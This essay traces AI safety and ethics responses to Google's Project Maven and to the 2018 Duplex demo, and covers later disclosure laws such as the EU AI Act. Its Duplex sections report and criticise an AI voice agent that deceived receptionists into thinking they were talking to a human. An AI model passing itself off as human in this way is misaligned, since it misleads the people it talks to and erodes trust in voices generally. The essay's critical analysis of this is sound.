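The safety camp's newsletters contained little about Maven. In a roundup published four days after the Principles, one alignment writer highlighted Google's promise to follow "best practices in AI safety research" and suggested that it was a good time for someone to write a paper on what those were. A week later, *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (Shah, 2018) linked to India's national AI strategy and a report on AI and international affairs, but to nothing about Google's military work.

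The same alignment roundup gave much more space to a paper by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, about militaries losing control of their own technology. Danzig argued that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because military decisions are often rushed and the human relies on machine readings to make them, and so is not an independent check. The roundup's writer found this argument compelling but did not apply it to Maven, though it was a strong reply to Google's defence of the project.

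The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, did more, although its coverage of Maven was thin. Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, mentions the project only in a link to an interview with FLI's president, Max Tegmark. But in July, at a large AI conference in Stockholm, Tegmark announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 220 organizations and 2,800 individuals had signed by early August, according to Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*.

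The academics who supported Google's employees had asked Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for a pledge in almost exactly those words. Google did not sign FLI's version, but Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis did, so the protesters' third demand was partly met through an organization from the safety camp. On weapons, at least, the two camps shared a cause and some of the same people. Musk, Stuart Russell, Bengio and Walsh also signed, and Asaro discussed the issue on FLI's podcast that month. In the same newsletter, FLI announced $2 million in grants for AGI safety research, with money from Musk.

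The pledge would not have stopped Maven, though. It covered weapons that kill without a human making the final decision, and Maven had human analysts, so a DeepMind researcher could have kept the pledge and still improved the Pentagon's object detector.

Worry about careless military AI can also be a reason to work with the Pentagon, because if cautious engineers refuse, it will buy from less cautious ones. Greg Allen, who had studied military AI at a Washington think tank, wrote that before Maven "nobody in the department had a clue" how to buy and use AI properly. This suggests that outside experts could have had real influence over how the military tested it. Google had little chance to show this, because it kept its involvement secret and then left. A supplier also has less influence if it is easy to replace, and several large companies had competed for Maven.

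### What happened to the pledge, and to Maven

The Pentagon replaced Google without much trouble. It had put another $100 million into Maven within about a month of the first news reports. The Intercept (2019) revealed that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff in an early 2019 email that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. This was consistent with the Principles, which distinguish general-purpose tools from custom ones, but hardly with what the employees had meant by refusing to outsource moral responsibility. Palantir, one of the military contractors they had not wanted Google to resemble, now builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon.

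In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this does not bind the Pentagon. Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, lost its Pentagon business and was challenging the government in court.

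This time one of the most prominent objectors came from the safety camp. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and that Google could not veto how the military used its models. He called the result "Shameful". In June 2018 Turner was posting on alignment forums, under the name TurnTrout, about how to stop an AI agent from breaking vases. Laura Nolan thought employees had lost much of their power since 2018, because layoffs had weakened their position and Google had made it harder to organize.

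## Why did the Google Duplex demo cause a backlash?

On 8 May 2018, while employees were still protesting against Maven, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded phone calls at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. In one, Duplex booked a haircut with a salon receptionist. In the other, it asked a restaurant employee for a table. Neither employee seemed to realize they were talking to a machine. The audience cheered, but critics elsewhere were appalled that Duplex had not identified itself.

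### How Duplex made a call

Duplex handled each turn of a conversation in three steps, according to *Google Duplex*, Google's launch post for the system (Leviathan and Matias, 2018). Speech recognition software first turned the other person's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which keeps track of earlier items in a sequence, then helped to work out a reply from the text, features of the audio, the conversation so far, and details such as the service wanted and the time of day. Context mattered because "OK for 4" could mean four people or four o'clock. Finally, speech synthesis software spoke the reply, partly by joining recorded sounds and partly by generating speech with Tacotron and WaveNet, developed at Google and DeepMind.

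The "um"s and "hmm"s that upset people had an engineering purpose. Google's engineers added them where the software joined very different sounds and where it needed to signal that it was still processing. In user studies, they found that conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so Duplex could respond to simple remarks in under a tenth of a second by using faster, less reliable models. The engineers sometimes found it helpful to add a delay after a complicated sentence.

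Duplex could not hold a general conversation. Google trained Duplex's language understanding separately for each task, using anonymized phone conversations, and planned to test it only on restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. When Duplex detected a task it could not complete, it signalled a human operator to take over.

### From the keynote to Google's promise

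The most quoted critic was Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and newspaper writer from the ethics camp. *Google’s assistant app is becoming convincingly human but some humans aren’t convinced* (Black, 2018) reproduces her tweet of 9 May, in which she objected to Duplex pretending to be human without disclosing that it was a bot, to the added "ummm" and "aaah", and to the cheering. She called it all "horrifying" and wrote that "Silicon Valley is ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing." She later called the demo "straight up, deliberate deception", according to the BBC's *Google to warn when humans chat with convincing bots*. She also wondered why nobody inside Google had stopped the project before it was presented on stage.

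Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wanted synthetic voices to sound synthetic. "Successful spoofing of any kind destroys trust," he wrote in a comment that Simon Willison's Weblog (2018) quoted on 10 May. Others had made similar demands before Duplex existed. In 2016 Toby Walsh, one of the AI professors who supported the Maven protest, proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law requiring machines to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He named it after the Victorian rule that a person with a red flag had to walk in front of a motor vehicle.

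Journalists then built stories around the tweets. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) took its headline from Tufekci, and the BBC, BuzzFeed News, Fortune and The Verge also quoted her. The argument did spread more widely, reaching a sports radio show in San Francisco, but someone who read all five articles could easily mistake one person's tweet for five pieces of evidence about public opinion.

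On the evening of 10 May, two days after the demo, Google promised to build Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and to make sure it was "appropriately identified". In *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself*, Statt took this to mean that Duplex would say aloud that it was an AI. But Google declined to tell BuzzFeed News whether it would disclose that an AI was calling, that the AI might be recording, or something else, according to Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

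### How much did the criticism change?

Google also claimed in its statement that it had stressed transparency "from the beginning". That is partly true. Leviathan and Matias had written in the launch post that transparency was a key part of giving people a good experience. But they described this as being clear about "the intent of the call", such as booking a haircut, and did not promise to disclose that the caller was a machine.

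Speaking to The Verge once the keynote was over, Google's staff accepted that it was up to the company to let people know they might be talking to software. Matias told CNET that Duplex would "likely" tell them. On 9 May Scott Huffman, an executive on the Assistant team, suggested the wording "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client." Several employees told Bloomberg that Google was still debating how human to make the technology.

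Google had probably already thought of disclosure, but the critics seem to have quickly turned a likely step into a public commitment. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) asked the better question of why Google had left disclosure out of the demo if it cared about it. Disclosure would have taken one more sentence at the start of each call.

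In late June Google let reporters play staff taking calls from Duplex at a Thai restaurant in New York and a hummus shop in California. By then Duplex said that it was an automated service and was recording the call. Pressman reports in *Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* that it did well on simple bookings but passed the call to a human operator when a reporter asked about allergies and a high chair. Google gave no date for a general release.

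A small group of Pixel phone owners received the feature that November. VentureBeat recorded a real call to a restaurant, and The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) raised concerns about how clearly Duplex had identified itself. Google had kept its disclosure promise loosely, as the wording allowed.

### Did Google deceive anyone?

The neurologist and blogger Steven Novella thought that Tufekci had misdescribed Google's aim. He argued in *AI Accurately Mimicking Humans* (Novella, 2018) that Google wanted people to feel comfortable with an automated service and was not manipulating them for selfish ends. He compared the reaction to earlier unease about in vitro fertilization and genetically modified food, but he saw no downside to requiring full disclosure for the time being.

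Whether Google deceived the receptionist depends on whether its method required the receptionist to believe something false. Novella is right that Google meant no harm, and the receptionist got an ordinary appointment out of the call. Duplex also never claimed to be a person. But good intentions don't rule out deception. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it medicine is deceiving the patient, even if the patient feels better.

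Thomas King, a researcher at Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, told TechCrunch that Google's experiments appeared "designed to deceive" because they tested whether people could tell the system from a human. The Loop's *Duplex shows Google failing at ethical and creative AI design* (2018) quotes him as adding that improving the user's experience did not necessarily require deceiving anyone. King may have been guessing about the hypothesis Google tested. Leviathan and Matias describe studies of how natural the speech sounded, but do not mention a test in which people had to spot the machine.

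Huffman gave the critics better evidence when he was asked about giving Duplex an obviously robotic voice and said, "People will probably hang up." If he was right, some of the people Duplex called cooperated because they did not know it was a machine. His colleague Ryan Germick, a designer, said on the same day that "we don't want to pretend to be a human", which is hard to reconcile with the recordings. One Google employee compared Duplex to the booking website OpenTable, which does not raise the same concern because nobody mistakes a web form for a person.

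According to the NZ Herald, MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposed as a bare minimum that a bot should answer truthfully when asked if it is a bot. This would rule out lying but would not have helped the salon receptionist, who had no reason to ask. An announcement at the start of the call would tell even people who suspect nothing that they are talking to a bot.

### The people who answered the phone

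Tufekci's tweets were about deception, but Google had also tested a product on people who had not agreed to take part. Leviathan and Matias say that their examples were calls to real businesses and that human operators monitored Duplex's calls while it learned a new task, but they don't mention asking the businesses for permission. Google told reporters that Duplex would call only numbers that companies had published for bookings or other business. That is a reasonable defence of the finished service, since a restaurant that publishes its number invites calls from strangers, but it is a weaker defence of the tests, because the restaurant has not agreed to help train software or appear in a keynote.

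Some critics suspected that Google had staged or edited the calls. Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* recounts that the employees did not name their business or ask for a phone number, and that there was no background noise. The article suggests that Google might simply have cut the names for privacy. If Google had staged the calls, the objection about consent would largely disappear, but Google would have misled its audience.

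Duplex saves its users time but takes up the time of the employees who answer phones, who are often badly paid. Grevatt (2018), in *Google's Duplex and Deception through Power and Dignity*, focused on this unequal position. Novella had a similar objection to ordinary robocalls, which took up his time while nobody at the other end gave up any. He also thought he might feel cheated if he had been patient and courteous with a caller that turned out to be inefficient code.

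Duplex could make more or less work for these employees, depending on the task. If it phones a shop once about its holiday hours and Google publishes the answer, it may save the shop twenty calls from customers. But it could increase the number of calls about bookings. A person who has to make the calls will probably try two or three restaurants, while someone with Duplex could have it try ten, and employees at nine of them would have answered a call that didn't lead to a booking. Madeline Lamo, a graduate student who studied harms from robots, pointed out that consumers would be able to make robocalls themselves. She described a character in the television comedy *The Office* who makes 50 restaurant reservations and sells them to desperate couples on Valentine's Day.

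Disclosing that a caller is a machine does not reduce the number of calls a receptionist has to answer. Limiting how many calls Duplex could make would help more, and Google said it was looking at safeguards against spam. Pichai said that 60% of small businesses had no online booking system, and Duplex could also bring such businesses customers who would never have phoned.

### Could anyone trust a voice again?

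Brand's worry went beyond Google. If a voice on the phone might always be a machine, people may start to distrust human callers, which harms everyone, including those who never use Duplex. In *Google's lifelike new assistant opens up a creepy Pandora's box*, Etzioni and Schoenick (2018) called for mandatory labels on AI-generated voices, pictures and videos, like those for genetically modified food.

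Labelling depends on people obeying the rules. A fraudster using a synthetic voice won't disclose it, and Google's promise could not change that. Labelling could even make things slightly worse if people came to assume that any voice without a label was human. Still, when a large and popular company passes off machines as people, it makes the practice seem normal. A clear rule would also make it easier to punish anyone who hid their use of a synthetic voice.

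Others expected people to adapt. A writer for Scientific American predicted that receptionists would get used to Duplex as they had to Siri, and recalled that people once feared microwave ovens. That may be right, but people came to trust microwave ovens after testing and regulation, which is closer to what the critics asked for than to what Google showed on stage.

### What the safety side wrote

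Miles Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of the safety camp. He made much the same demand as Tufekci, in a calmer tone. Before Google issued its statement, he told a reporter that many people had pointed out the risks of AIs "masquerading as humans", which Duplex seemed to normalize. He said Google should at least consider telling people they were talking to an AI, which he thought would also teach the public how advanced AI had become. Brundage had recently co-written a report on malicious uses of AI that discussed copying a person's voice to fool a listener.

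Jack Clark of OpenAI covered the demo in his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, reporting that many people thought it "pretty dubious ethically" for an AI to collect information from poorly paid workers without saying that it belonged to a hugely profitable company. He did not plainly say that he agreed. He thought the criticism came from a worry that AI was advancing faster than the rest of society's infrastructure. In an item about Microsoft's plan to sell custom synthetic voices, he cited Duplex and argued for trying out automated systems widely, in many settings, to learn how the public responds. He did not discuss consent there, although Google's calls were this kind of experiment and the lack of consent was part of what had gone wrong.

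Technical researchers seem to have been less interested in Duplex. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), published six days after the demo, covered a debate game for training AI and a self-driving car service in Texas, but not Duplex. *The Alignment Newsletter #7* (Shah, 2018) left it out as well. On LessWrong, no post title from 10 to 21 May mentions Duplex, though users posted a link to an essay on AI by Henry Kissinger and a two-part attack on Steven Pinker's chapter about existential threats. Comments under those posts may have discussed Duplex, and safety researchers may have tweeted about it. Still, the newsletter and forum suggest that they did not see a machine passing for human on the phone as a research problem.

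The Pixel Envy blog post *Google Duplex and AI Ethics* called it more practical to question systems like Duplex than to worry about self-aware robots destroying humanity.

### Disclosure rules since 2018

State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's bot bill in February 2018, three months before the Duplex demo, when legislators were worried about fake accounts on social media. The demo may have given his supporters a vivid example, but it cannot have prompted the bill. The law passed in September 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It probably does not cover Duplex's calls, because it applies to bots that communicate with people online, and only when someone uses one to mislead them about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

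The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to what Tufekci and Walsh wanted. Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The rule applies even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and the delays that the European Commission proposed in 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act. Violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Duplex call with no announcement would clearly violate the rule, because Google had worked hard to make the voice sound human.

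Google still phones businesses for its users. In July 2025 it expanded across the United States a feature that calls local shops to ask about prices and availability. Businesses can opt out. Google said each call begins by announcing that an automated system is calling from Google on behalf of a user. This is close to the sentence Huffman suggested the day after the demo, but it adds the word "automated", which is important because a receptionist in 2018 could easily have mistaken "the Google assistant" for a Google employee.
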